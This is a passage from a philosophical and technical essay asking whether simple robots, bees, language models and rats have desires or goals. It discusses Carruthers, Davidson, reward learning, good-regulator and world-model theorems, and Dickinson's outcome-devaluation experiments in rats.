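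The line follower has nothing like this, because its reading of the offset leads to one steering command and can't serve any other goal. The map robot easily meets the requirement, because it can use the record "junction 3 to junction 8, 2 km" on the way to the depot, on the way back, or on a trip to the harbour.

That result is the main problem for Carruthers's account, because a satnav meets its conditions for the same reason. A satnav only gives advice, but connecting it to the steering wheel would hardly give it desires. Carruthers would ask for more than this reaction, since he challenges anyone who adds a further condition, such as consciousness, to show that our concept of desire requires it. That challenge is fair, but the satnav example does suggest that our ordinary concept requires something more.

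### Do bees have the concepts?

Carruthers's critics disagree about whether his conditions are too weak or of the wrong kind. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, accepts that bees compute with structured representations but denies that these contain concepts. He starts from a claim that Carruthers defends elsewhere, that animal minds consist mostly of specialised modules. A bee seems to find its way by gravity and smell inside the hive, and by the sun outside. Suppose that only the indoor module can represent the smell of wax and only the outdoor one can represent blue. While inside, the bee could then think that the hive smells of wax but not that it is blue, and while outside, the reverse. Aguilera Dreyse doubts that two representations with such different roles amount to one concept of a hive.

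Carruthers also appeals to Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that the flower is yellow and that the hive is green should also be able to think that the flower is green and that the hive is yellow. Carruthers weakens this to require only that a creature can recombine *some* of its concepts. Aguilera Dreyse objects that a module with a few symbols and a fixed set of permitted combinations would pass, even though it could never use those symbols for anything new.

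The colours in Carruthers's examples are invented, so the argument depends on how isolated a bee's modules are. He thinks it implausible that a bee consists entirely of separate systems, each running from the senses to behaviour. At least five would have to repeat the same calculations of direction and distance, which would waste brain tissue. But the saving in tissue doesn't show that the systems share a store of beliefs, because they could share only the calculations.

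The map robot does rather well by the critics' standard. If its map has 20 junctions, it can represent a trip from any junction to any other, 380 trips in all. Its vocabulary is tiny, but within it the robot meets even the strong constraint, so anyone who denies that the robot wants anything needs a different reason.

Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, questions the demand for separate, structured states. In many artificial neural networks, every connection helps to store everything the network has learned, so no part is *the* belief that it will rain. Such networks can still generalise in ways that seem to need structure. Jeffrey Elman trained one on sentences in which the word "boy" appeared only as a subject. It still predicted "boy" as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to", because it had learned that "boy"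 otherwise behaves like "girl" and "man". Calvo Garzón argues that if ants and bees have minds, plants do too, and he takes this to count against Carruthers's standard.

One can doubt the conclusion about plants and still accept the worry about structure. Nobody knows whether human brains store beliefs as separate items. If we learned that they don't, we would drop the requirement for separate storage rather than conclude that people have no desires.

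### Davidson and the dog at the oak

Donald Davidson also explained action by desires and beliefs. On his account, someone acts with an intention if she has a favourable attitude toward some kind of action, believes that her action is of that kind, and the attitude and belief together cause the action in the right way. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) illustrates the causal condition with Smith, who boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief caused him to board, but he gets where he wanted to go by luck.

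Davidson, however, argued that having beliefs and desires also requires language. He borrowed Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat toward an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog stands barking up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up that tree, but it is unclear whether the dog thinks of it as an oak, as the oldest tree in sight, or as the tree the cat climbed last week. Davidson held that each belief depends for its content on many others, and that without speech, nothing in a dog's behaviour shows which of these others it has. He also argued that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, and that we get this idea from talking with others about things we can all observe.

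Neither robot comes close to meeting Davidson's conditions. The map robot can delete a closed road from its map, but it has no concept of its map being wrong. Giving it a voice wouldn't be enough, because Davidson thought a machine's words have meaning only if the machine has a suitable history of interacting with the things they refer to.

Babies are the obvious counterexample. A hungry ten-month-old reaching for a spoon seems to want the food as plainly as anyone does. Carruthers also cites people who have lost their language through aphasia. Davidson has a good reply about them, because people who lose their speech may keep the concepts they acquired with it, but his answer about babies is weaker. He admitted that we lack a good vocabulary for the stage between mindless behaviour and thought, yet we already describe the baby as wanting the food.

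The story of the dog shows at most that we can't express its thought exactly in our own words. We can still describe the thought by saying *of* that tree that the dog thinks the cat is in it.

Lynne Rudder Baker once set a different condition, which would exclude every machine. She argued that forming an intention means thinking "I shall do this", which requires a first-person perspective that information processing cannot produce. Berkich replies that an agent needs only to represent, of itself, that its action will have a certain result. His example is a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and would lose seconds if he had to think about himself before climbing a tree. The map robot marks its own position on its map and computes where each turn will take it, so it may already meet Berkich's condition. Baker later allowed that a dog can reason about where it buried its bone without any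 concept of itself.

### What reward teaches

People tend to pursue what they desire, enjoy getting it and keep thinking about it. Timothy Schroeder traced these effects to a single cause, the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. In his view, this system's output produces a kind of unconscious learning that makes rewarded responses more likely. He concluded that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning, and that action and pleasure are normal effects of desire rather than part of it.

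By this standard, neither the line follower nor the map robot wants anything, since neither learns. But suppose the turn-list robot had to learn its turns, with a reward of 10 for stopping at the red gate and no reward before that. The robot keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every action it calculates an error,

*R* + *γQ*(next situation, best action) − *Q*(this situation, this action),

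where *R* is the reward it has just received and *γ*, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. It then changes its estimate by half the error.

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the robot happens to make the right choices on its first three trips. The table shows its estimates after each trip.

| After trip | Turning right at the church | Stopping at the red gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
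| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The robot never receives a reward at the church. The turn there gains value only because it leads to the gate, and its estimated value approaches 9 with more trips.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems get goals from learning of this kind, though his argument is about agency rather than desire. He compares such robots with AlexNet, a network that learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct labels. AlexNet learned to respond selectively, which would make it an agent on Dretske's theory. But its answer to one picture didn't affect which picture came next, so it could never learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin therefore argues that agency requires learning that is sensitive to how an output affects later inputs and rewards. A language model that has only learned to predict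 the next word of existing text doesn't meet this requirement, for the same reason as AlexNet, though further training by reinforcement learning could change that.

The map robot also fails, even though it plans, because a programmer supplied its map and goal. It would qualify if it built the map from its own trips and learned which places brought rewards. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) suggests that systems that learn by reward and use a model of their surroundings to plan ahead may even act for reasons.

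A copy of the learning robot is the hardest case for this view. Someone could record what the trained robot does in every situation and train a second robot to imitate it. The two would drive identically, but Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because the value of getting to the gate shaped its learning but not the copy's. He accepts that, for the same reason, an exact replica of an adult human, assembled by chance in a swamp, wouldn't at first be an agent. This seems hard to accept, because if the replica were thirsty and reached for a glass of water, "it wants a drink" would explain the movement as well as it does for anyone else.

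Schroeder's theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days even if it could never move, feel pleased by the sun or be sorry when it rained, as long as it represented sunny days and the representation drove its learning. Defenders can compare this with the discovery that water is H₂O. People had long been able to recognise water, but chemistry showed that some of their ideas about it were wrong. The comparison would be stronger if it were clear that the reward system's basic function is learning. Carolyn Morillo identified the system's activity with pleasure, and other researchers link it to incentive salience, the pull that a reward exerts whether or not one enjoys it.

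### Having something to lose

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argued that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo senses and moves, but he thought sensing and moving amount to purpose only in a being that has needs. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an animal has to keep taking in matter and energy to exist, so finding food matters to it.

The map robot is as well off at the quarry as at the depot. Programming it to return to a charger when its battery runs low wouldn't do much to change that, since a robot with a flat battery is still intact and will work again when someone plugs it in.

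Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea from metabolism to behaviour. The heart ought to pump because the other organs depend on it, and it depends on them. They argue that habits can be similarly interdependent. Each time someone acts on a habit, she strengthens the nerves and muscles behind it. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a network of habits that support one another can have its own conditions for survival, and actions can go well or badly for it.

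They then set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must start an action in relation to a goal, and while acting it must compensate for disturbances or try other means. It must also end the action appropriately, by recognising success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up in a way that makes sense given its other goals. Including giving up helps account for the driver who turns back at the first closed road, since giving up can be part of pursuing goals.

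The line follower compensates for shoves, but it doesn't recognise success and stops wherever the paint ends. The map robot meets all three requirements in outline. It sets off because of its destination entry, finds a detour, stops at junction 14, and can switch from the depot to the harbour when the harbour becomes the better choice. However, Barandiaran and Rama think such behaviour matters to a system when it helps maintain the organisation that produces it, and the robot's trips don't do this.

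However, many desires have little to do with staying alive, and some work against it. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and a woman may want her grandchildren to do well long after her death. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that she maintains a web of habits and concerns that includes caring for her family. This answer covers her case, but if everything a person cares about counts as part of the self she maintains, self-maintenance no longer explains caring.

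In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin uses reproduction to make a related point about experiences that feel good or bad. Animals have such experiences about events outside their bodies. A non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these experiences, and Butlin assumes that conscious experience depends only on internal processes. A follower of Jonas would probably reject that assumption, since Jonas thinks a machine's processes differ in the way that matters from those of a creature that can die.

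The talk *Desire homuncularism* offers a version of the idea that doesn't require life. It draws on Dennett's late view that genuine minds consist of parts with simpler forms of caring, and on work by Terrence Deacon. A stereotypical company has one aim, profit, and replacing an employee doesn't change it. A volunteer club's aims come from its members, so they shift when people join or leave. The club is also harder to fool, because someone would have to satisfy or deceive each member separately, whereas altering the numbers in a spreadsheet could make a company appear to reach its aim.

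The map robot is like the company. If someone changes its recorded position to "junction 14", it will stop in the middle of the street as if it had reached its goal. *Desire homuncularism* makes a similar claim about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and suggests it may also hold for large language models. It quotes Keith Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but want nothing. The talk leaves open whether clubs and nations would have moral status on this view.

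Resistance to being fooled is a matter of degree, since a sweetener can fool even a person's taste for sugar. Deacon's series begins with two physical processes that keep each other from running down, and if these processes don't care about anything in the ordinary sense, he still has to explain how caring arises.

### Feeling

Searle, who denied that thermostats have beliefs, argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could become so. Galen Strawson linked desire to pleasure and displeasure, because he thought that nothing can be *about* anything without consciousness and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to desire. He also imagined creatures that could feel pleased or displeased at how things turned out but could not act. They would seem to want the things that pleased them, so Strawson concluded that action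 isn't essential to desire.

If wanting requires feeling, we can't tell from how the robots drive whether they want anything. The line follower and the map robot presumably feel nothing, but we infer this from how they are built, and no test with barriers or repainted lines would confirm it.

Much wanting goes on without feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but rarely thinks about them. It also suggests that an unnoticed desire for a new inkstand might make someone clumsy enough to break the old one. A defender of Strawson's view can reply that Ben is disposed to feel pleased when he gets the skates, and that this disposition is the desire. The reply covers both cases, but it ties desire less closely to consciousness. It may also get the order wrong, since people usually seem to be pleased *because* they got what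 they wanted, in which case the wanting came first.

Whether a state is conscious may be a separate question from whether it plays the role of a good or bad feeling. Butlin proposes that such a feeling picks out something present or imagined, such as a view or a bruise, and leads the system to treat that thing as good or bad in how it acts. An animal that turns left at a junction simply because of past training isn't treating the junction as good or bad. The turn-list robot's "church, right" is the same kind of connection. Researchers could check whether a machine has a state with this role by examining how the machine works, but they would still need a theory of consciousness to find out whether it felt anything.

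### Woodfield's analogy

Even if the map robot wants nothing, it seems natural to call junction 14 its goal. In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield argued that a goal, in the core sense, is something an agent wants. When people speak of a torpedo's or a plant's goal, they extend this idea by analogy to systems with an inner state that functions somewhat like a desire. His account doesn't require torpedoes to have intentions, which answers the objection that they have none.

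Nagel objected that the analogy is unnecessary and obscure. Physiologists don't need to identify an inner state that resembles a desire to show that the body regulates the water content of the blood. Such a state would also be hard to identify, since the kidneys, several hormones and thirst all contribute.

Woodfield's account fits some systems better than others. The map robot's entry resembles a desire in many ways: it persists until the robot arrives, it combines with the map, and another destination can override it. The line follower's reference value has almost none of these features, and may not even be a stored number. People who say the line follower has a goal are more likely describing what it does, as Nagel thought.

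### Frustrated desires and moral concern

According to one theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. On this theory, anything that has desires has interests, so it matters which systems have desires.

| Requirement for wanting | Line follower | Map robot | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured beliefs and desires | No | Yes | Yes, according to Carruthers |
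| Language | No | No | No, since its dance falls far short of Davidson's standard |
| Learning from reward | No | No | Yes |
| Maintaining itself | No | No | Yes |
| Feeling | Presumably no | Presumably no | Disputed |

Carruthers holds that even pain matters morally because the sufferer wants it to stop. People given certain forms of morphine say that the pain feels the same but that they no longer care. He infers that we should ask whether a creature's desires can be frustrated, rather than whether it can feel pain. The morphine cases show that a sensation can remain after the wish to be rid of it has gone. But the patients were conscious throughout, so their reports leave open whether a frustrated desire would matter in a creature that felt nothing.

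Carruthers thinks that bees and jumping spiders have desires, so he concludes that sympathy for them makes sense, but he denies that it is required. He argues that a man who finds his family's murderer sinking in quicksand does nothing wrong if he feels no sympathy, even though the murderer is suffering. Carruthers concedes that the murderer, unlike a bee, is guilty, and replies that being an invertebrate might also cancel the claim to sympathy. He doesn't explain why it should, and leaves that to moral theory. He agrees that a boy who pulls the legs off ants for fun does wrong, but says this is because the boy believes he is making them suffer and because he will develop a bad character.

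Utilitarians who count satisfied and frustrated desires can't easily exclude insects, because on their view "frustrated desire is frustrated desire", whoever has it. Carruthers treats this as an objection to utilitarianism, since he is certain that insects have no direct claims on us. Someone less certain could instead accept utilitarianism and conclude that we owe insects some concern.

The map robot meets Carruthers's conditions for having desires, so a barrier across the road frustrates its desire, and by his argument sympathy would make sense. If fulfilled desires are good in themselves, a company with a thousand parked robots could do a little good for each one by changing its destination to the junction where it already stands. Anyone who finds this absurd needs either a stricter theory of desire or a different theory of what makes a life go well. One option is that only beings with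 good or bad experiences have interests. Butlin thinks that having such experiences is arguably sufficient for moral status and may be necessary. If it is necessary, a bee's moral status depends on whether it feels anything, however well it combines its beliefs and desires.

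## Mathematical results: what good control requires inside the controller

Several theorems have roughly the form "every controller that does this job well must contain this kind of state." Given such a theorem, an observer who sees a controller do the job well can infer that the state is there without looking inside. The states these theorems require carry information about the world, and the theorist or the user supplies the goal.

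### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a good regulator must model the system it regulates, and concluded that the brain must model its environment. Their proof supports only a much weaker claim.

In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby first describe success as reaching a set of good outcomes, as when a hunter allows for the wind and hits a pheasant. For the proof, however, they define an optimal regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy,

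*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose gusts push the line follower left or right equally often. Steering against the gust keeps it on the line, and steering with the gust puts it in the ditch. If the robot picks a direction by tossing a coin, the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the robot steers against the gust 90% of the time, and to zero if it always does.

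The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same state with two actions that led to different outcomes, it could choose the action with the more common outcome slightly more often. This would make the outcomes' probabilities more unequal and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and using only one of them works equally well. The simplest optimal regulator therefore assigns a single action to each state. In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from states to actions.

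By that standard, the line follower's steering rule is a model of its offset. If one action suits every state, even a regulator that always takes that action counts as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state and so never has to infer anything hidden. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that regulators that aren't models may do equally well, but call them unnecessarily complex.

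The entropy criterion matters most for the question of goals. A robot that always steers with the gust ends up in the ditch every time, so its outcomes have zero entropy, just like those of the robot that always stays on the line. By the theorem's definition, both robots are optimal regulators.

### A memory that must serve any order

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) asked when a regulator must store a model. His answer depends on the regulator receiving information in two rounds, with limited memory in between.

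Suppose the map robot hears reports overnight about whether a bridge is open and receives its delivery order in the morning. The bridge is worth trying for an urgent order if there is at least a 20% chance that it is open, and for a less urgent one if the chance is at least 80%. If every order had a threshold of 50%, the robot would need to remember only whether the chance was above 50%. But if orders can have any threshold, it must remember the chance itself. For example, if an order has a threshold of 63%, the robot should try the bridge when the chance is 65% but not when it is 60%.

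The robot doesn't need to remember whether it heard the news on the radio or from a passing driver, unless the source changes the probability of any state of the world. If it has reason to save memory, it should drop such details and keep only the probability of each state given the reports, encoded in some form.

Wentworth's general result needs four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions;
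- it has to store early information until later information arrives;
- it stores as little as possible;
- the later information can set enough different tasks that any two different probability distributions call for different decisions in at least one of them.

This is a model in a much fuller sense than Conant and Ashby's. Wentworth defined optimal decisions by expected utility and was unsure whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge would also work for entropy. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a version for entropy with imperfect knowledge.

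The delivery order comes from outside, and the argument depends on the robot not knowing it in advance. That uncertainty is why the robot has to remember the bridge accurately. So the memory that Wentworth's theorem guarantees is about the bridge and isn't tied to any particular delivery.

### Doorstops and detectives

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, even if the regulator can't fully observe it.

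The observer first chooses a "good set" of acceptable combinations of the agent's state and the environment's state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations that the system never leaves after entering. For each internal state of the agent, the observer then lists the environment states that occur with it in this collection, and treats the list as what the agent believes possible.

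The proof shows that these beliefs update consistently. Because the system never leaves the collection, any environment state on the agent's current list must lead to one on its next list, given the action and the sensor reading. Conversely, if the lists update in this way, the collection is closed.

Suppose there is no wind, and the line follower stores its latest reading and corrects half of it at each step. The observer chooses "within 10 cm of the line" as the good set. If the readings are accurate, the offset halves at every step, so a robot that starts in this set stays there. The observer can say that when the stored reading is 8, the robot believes it is 8 cm from the line.

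The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state and so can be interpreted as having one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. A detective who rules out suspects as clues come in is at the other extreme, because the detective's changing states reflect real knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure where a system falls between the two.

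Virgo and colleagues' theorem includes goals through a "normative map", which lists, for each internal state, the environment states in which the agent's goal is satisfied. But this map only restates the good set, which the observer chose. If the painted line runs 1 metre from the kerb, another observer could choose "within 2 metres of the kerb" instead. The theorem would still hold, but the same robot would have a different goal. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and present their work as part of an attempt to make Dennett's intentional stance precise.

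### The line follower in a steady wind

Control theorists have a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. If a feedback controller in a linear system brings an error to zero despite a persistent disturbance, and still does so when the machine's properties change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

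For the line follower, a steady wind that pushes it 1 cm to the right at every step has the same effect as the sloping road, so the robot that corrects half its offset again settles 2 cm off. To remove this error, an engineer can add a stored number, *w*, that starts at zero and grows by a tenth of the offset at every step:

*w*(next) = *w* + 0.1*y*.

The robot now steers by 0.5*y* + *w*, so its offset follows

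*y*(next) = *y* − (0.5*y* + *w*) + 1.

| Step | Offset without *w* (cm) | Offset with *w* (cm) | Stored number *w* (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −0.03 | 1.01 |

The stored number, *w*, is a running sum of past offsets, multiplied by 0.1. It stops changing only when the offset is zero, and the offset can stay at zero only if *w* cancels the wind. So *w* settles at 1 cm if the wind pushes 1 cm per step, or at 3 cm if it pushes 3 cm per step. If the wind suddenly drops, the robot keeps steering against the earlier wind and drifts up to 1.65 cm to the left before *w* runs down.

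The robot needs such a state because, on the line, its sensor reads zero regardless of the wind. Without memory, the robot would respond to every zero reading with the same steering command, but a 1 cm wind and a 3 cm wind require different commands. So something other than the current reading has to differ between the two cases.

What the controller must store also depends on how the wind changes. Suppose the wind pushes the robot by 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0 cm in a repeating cycle. A running sum of its offsets can't keep the robot on the line, because the sum stays constant while the offset is zero, but the wind keeps changing. The controller needs a part that can produce the cycle by itself. Two stored numbers are enough, because each push equals the previous push minus the one before that.

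A robot with a wind gauge could avoid storing anything by steering against each push as the gauge measures it. Conant and Ashby thought this kind of regulation superior. Their example was a cow whose skin senses icy air, so that its body produces more heat before its blood cools. Unlike the running sum, this method requires an accurately calibrated gauge. If the gauge reads 10% low, a robot that also corrects half its offset settles 0.2 cm from the line.

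Neither robot contains any information about the depot, and either would still follow the line if it were repainted to lead to the quarry. The running sum also doesn't distinguish the wind from a change in the target. If the air is still but the painted line shifts 1 cm to the left at every step, the offset behaves exactly the same way and *w* again settles at 1 cm.

### Questioning a general agent

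In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The wind controller, by contrast, has one fixed job.

The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. An action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A "world model" is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent sees the current state, remembers what has happened and never acts at random.

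A simple goal is to bring about a condition now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained in sequence, as in "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or joined by "or". The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest chain. The agent must also satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*,

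chance of success ≥ (1 − *δ*) × best possible chance of success.

With *δ* = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

One can extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose the agent is a robot that will press a button ten times. Each press opens a gate with probability 0.3, and the gate closes again before the next press. The robot's goal is either to sound its horn first and then get the gate open at most *k* times, or to flash its lights first and then get it open more than *k* times.

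If *k* is 2, the first option has a 38% chance of success and the second has 62%. The regret bound requires at least 56%, so the robot has to flash its lights. If *k* is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it has to sound its horn. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3 for the gate's probability of opening. Ten presses aren't enough to distinguish this gate from one that opens with a probability of 0.34, because the robot would switch at the same point for both. With 100 presses, an optimal robot would switch at 30 for this gate and at 34 for the other.

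In general, if *p* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

A goal with 100 presses has depth 201, so for this gate and *δ* = 0.1 the error is at most about 0.05. With 10,000 presses, it is at most about 0.005. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets its bound for deep enough goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

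The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If the robot has two buttons and its goal is to have the gate open at the next step, it only needs to know which button is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the buttons' probabilities of working were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.31 and 0.30. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals is not enough to work out useful limits on the probabilities.

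*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, if *δ* is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet that the gate opens on one press than that it stays shut for four presses in a row, but would rather bet that it stays shut for three presses in a row than that it opens on one. Then *p* ≥ (1 − *p*)⁴ and *p* ≤ (1 − *p*)³, so *p* is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

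The extension also covers agents that can't observe everything. Even when all states look the same to the agent, its choices still reveal the probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If there is no penalty for delay, the agent can also act at random after its first action and still do as well as possible.

This limits what the theorem implies about ordinary tasks. In a finite road network where every junction is reachable, a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach junction 14 with probability 1. By the theorem's standard, the robot is perfect at this goal, although it knows nothing about the roads. An agent needs that knowledge when it has to choose between options with uncertain outcomes.

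Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model of the world. But Herbert, the can-collecting robot, had only one task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For agents it does cover, the theorem shows that someone could recover a model from the policy, but not that the agent uses one to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and every goal would also satisfy the theorem's conditions without doing any planning.

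In all these cases, the goal is an input. The experimenter gives the robot an either-or goal and works out the probabilities from what it does. The proof requires the agent to respond to the goal, but it doesn't show how the agent stores the goal or whether it would have any goal if nobody supplied one.

### One route, several goals

Planning combines a world model with a goal to produce a policy. Richens and colleagues use the policy and the goal to recover the model, while inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and a model to recover the goal. Someone watching an unfamiliar animal or machine may have only its behaviour, and must then infer both its goal and how it chooses its actions.

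Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from the way it chooses actions. They describe an agent as a reward function, which scores each outcome, plus a planner, which turns those scores into actions. Many such pairs produce the same behaviour. A robot that drives to the depot every morning might value the depot most and choose the best option. It might instead value the depot least and always choose the worst option. Or it might follow a stored list of turns regardless of its values, which could then be anything.

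Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to rule out the last two descriptions, even though they sound perverse. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, and a planner that ignores its values can be paired with the simplest values possible, such as zero for everything. To choose between the pairs, an observer has to assume something about how the agent makes decisions.

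A 2016 result by Amin and Singh implies that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent has to maximise its utility perfectly, observe everything and carry its goal unchanged into each new environment. These assumptions rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives in advance. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who cite the result in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think the assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

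Mistaken beliefs also make it harder to infer goals from behaviour. According to Arghal and colleagues, Bellot and co-authors proved in 2025 that differences between an agent's world model and the real environment, and shifts to unfamiliar conditions, strictly limit what an observer can infer about the agent's goals. Suppose two robots take the same 5 km road to the depot every morning, but only one has the alternative 7 km road on its map. An observer who correctly infers that both are heading for the depot still can't predict what each will do if a barrier blocks the 5 km road. A robot that drives to the harbour may be trying to reach the harbour, or it may be looking for the depot with a bad map.

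### What a theorem about goals would have to show

These theorems are mainly about models of the world. Where they require an internal state, the usual argument is that two situations produce the same current input but call for different actions, so something inside the controller must differ between them. In the examples, the situations differ in the wind, the bridge or the gate.

The same argument would work for a goal if the timing were reversed. Suppose the map robot is told its destination only once, at dawn, and discovers which roads are closed only as it drives. Suppose also that there are 19 possible destinations, and that for any two of them, some pattern of closures calls for different turns at the same point. A robot that always takes the best route then needs at least 19 distinguishable memory states. Four on-off switches would be too few, because they have only 16 settings.

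This would prove that the robot retains information about its destination, but the turn-list robot could do that too, using a selector that picks one of 19 separate lists. To establish a represented goal as Ward's test requires, a theorem would have to show that the same stored state guides different actions as the roads change, and that the controller doesn't have a separate list for each destination. A limit on the controller's size might establish the second condition, since a small enough controller would have no room for the lists and might have to combine a stored destination with a shared map.

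Even such a theorem would cover only goals that vary. A controller needs memory to distinguish destinations it might have been given, but the line follower's reference value is always zero, and a salmon has only one life plan. If a goal never changes, its effects can be built into the wiring, as in the robot that steers directly by −0.5*y*. Home streams do vary between salmon, so each fish must retain something about its own to return there.

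## Animal experiments: changing the value or the cause of an outcome

An experimenter can't set a rat's goal directly, but can make its food repulsive to it, or deliver the food whatever the rat does, and then see whether its behaviour changes. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his co-workers defined goal-directed action by how it responds to these two changes. By their definition, an action is goal-directed only if it meets both of the following criteria.

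- **Value:** the action depends on whether the animal currently wants the outcome, so the animal should act less when it no longer wants it.
- **Cause:** the action depends on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome, so the animal should act less when acting makes no difference.

Psychologists who use this definition usually call a learned action that fails these tests a habit. A habit is a response that a situation triggers however much the animal now values the outcome. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still get food every time, so food can be the end state of its behaviour without being its goal in Dickinson's sense.

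### Food that makes the rat ill

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be working for the food, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the pressing. To separate these possibilities, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press for one type of food and also gave them another type that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever again, the experimental group pressed less than the control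 group.

Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had acquired an aversion. A dislike of the place where they had eaten the food probably doesn't explain it either. In one of the two experiments, the foods alternated within each session, so both groups had eaten both foods under nearly the same conditions. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food they now disliked, so the rats must have learned which food the lever produced, as well as having acquired a tendency to press.

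The experimenters delivered no food during this test, a procedure psychologists call testing in extinction. If pressing had produced the nauseating food, each delivery would have punished the rat for pressing, and even a pure habit would have weakened. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* shows this effect in rats. In extinction, the rats pressed just as much whether or not they had an aversion to the food. Those with the aversion visited the food tray less, so the aversion had worked. When pressing produced the food again, one group with the aversion soon pressed less than rats without it.

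Many laboratories now use two levers that produce different foods, and let the animal eat its fill of one food before the test. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats were tested for five minutes without rewards, and they pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less often than the other lever. A general loss of appetite would have reduced pressing on both levers.

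### What long training changes

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluation disappears with practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the experimenters devalued the food, but rats that had made 500 did not. The usual interpretation is that pressing had become a habit.

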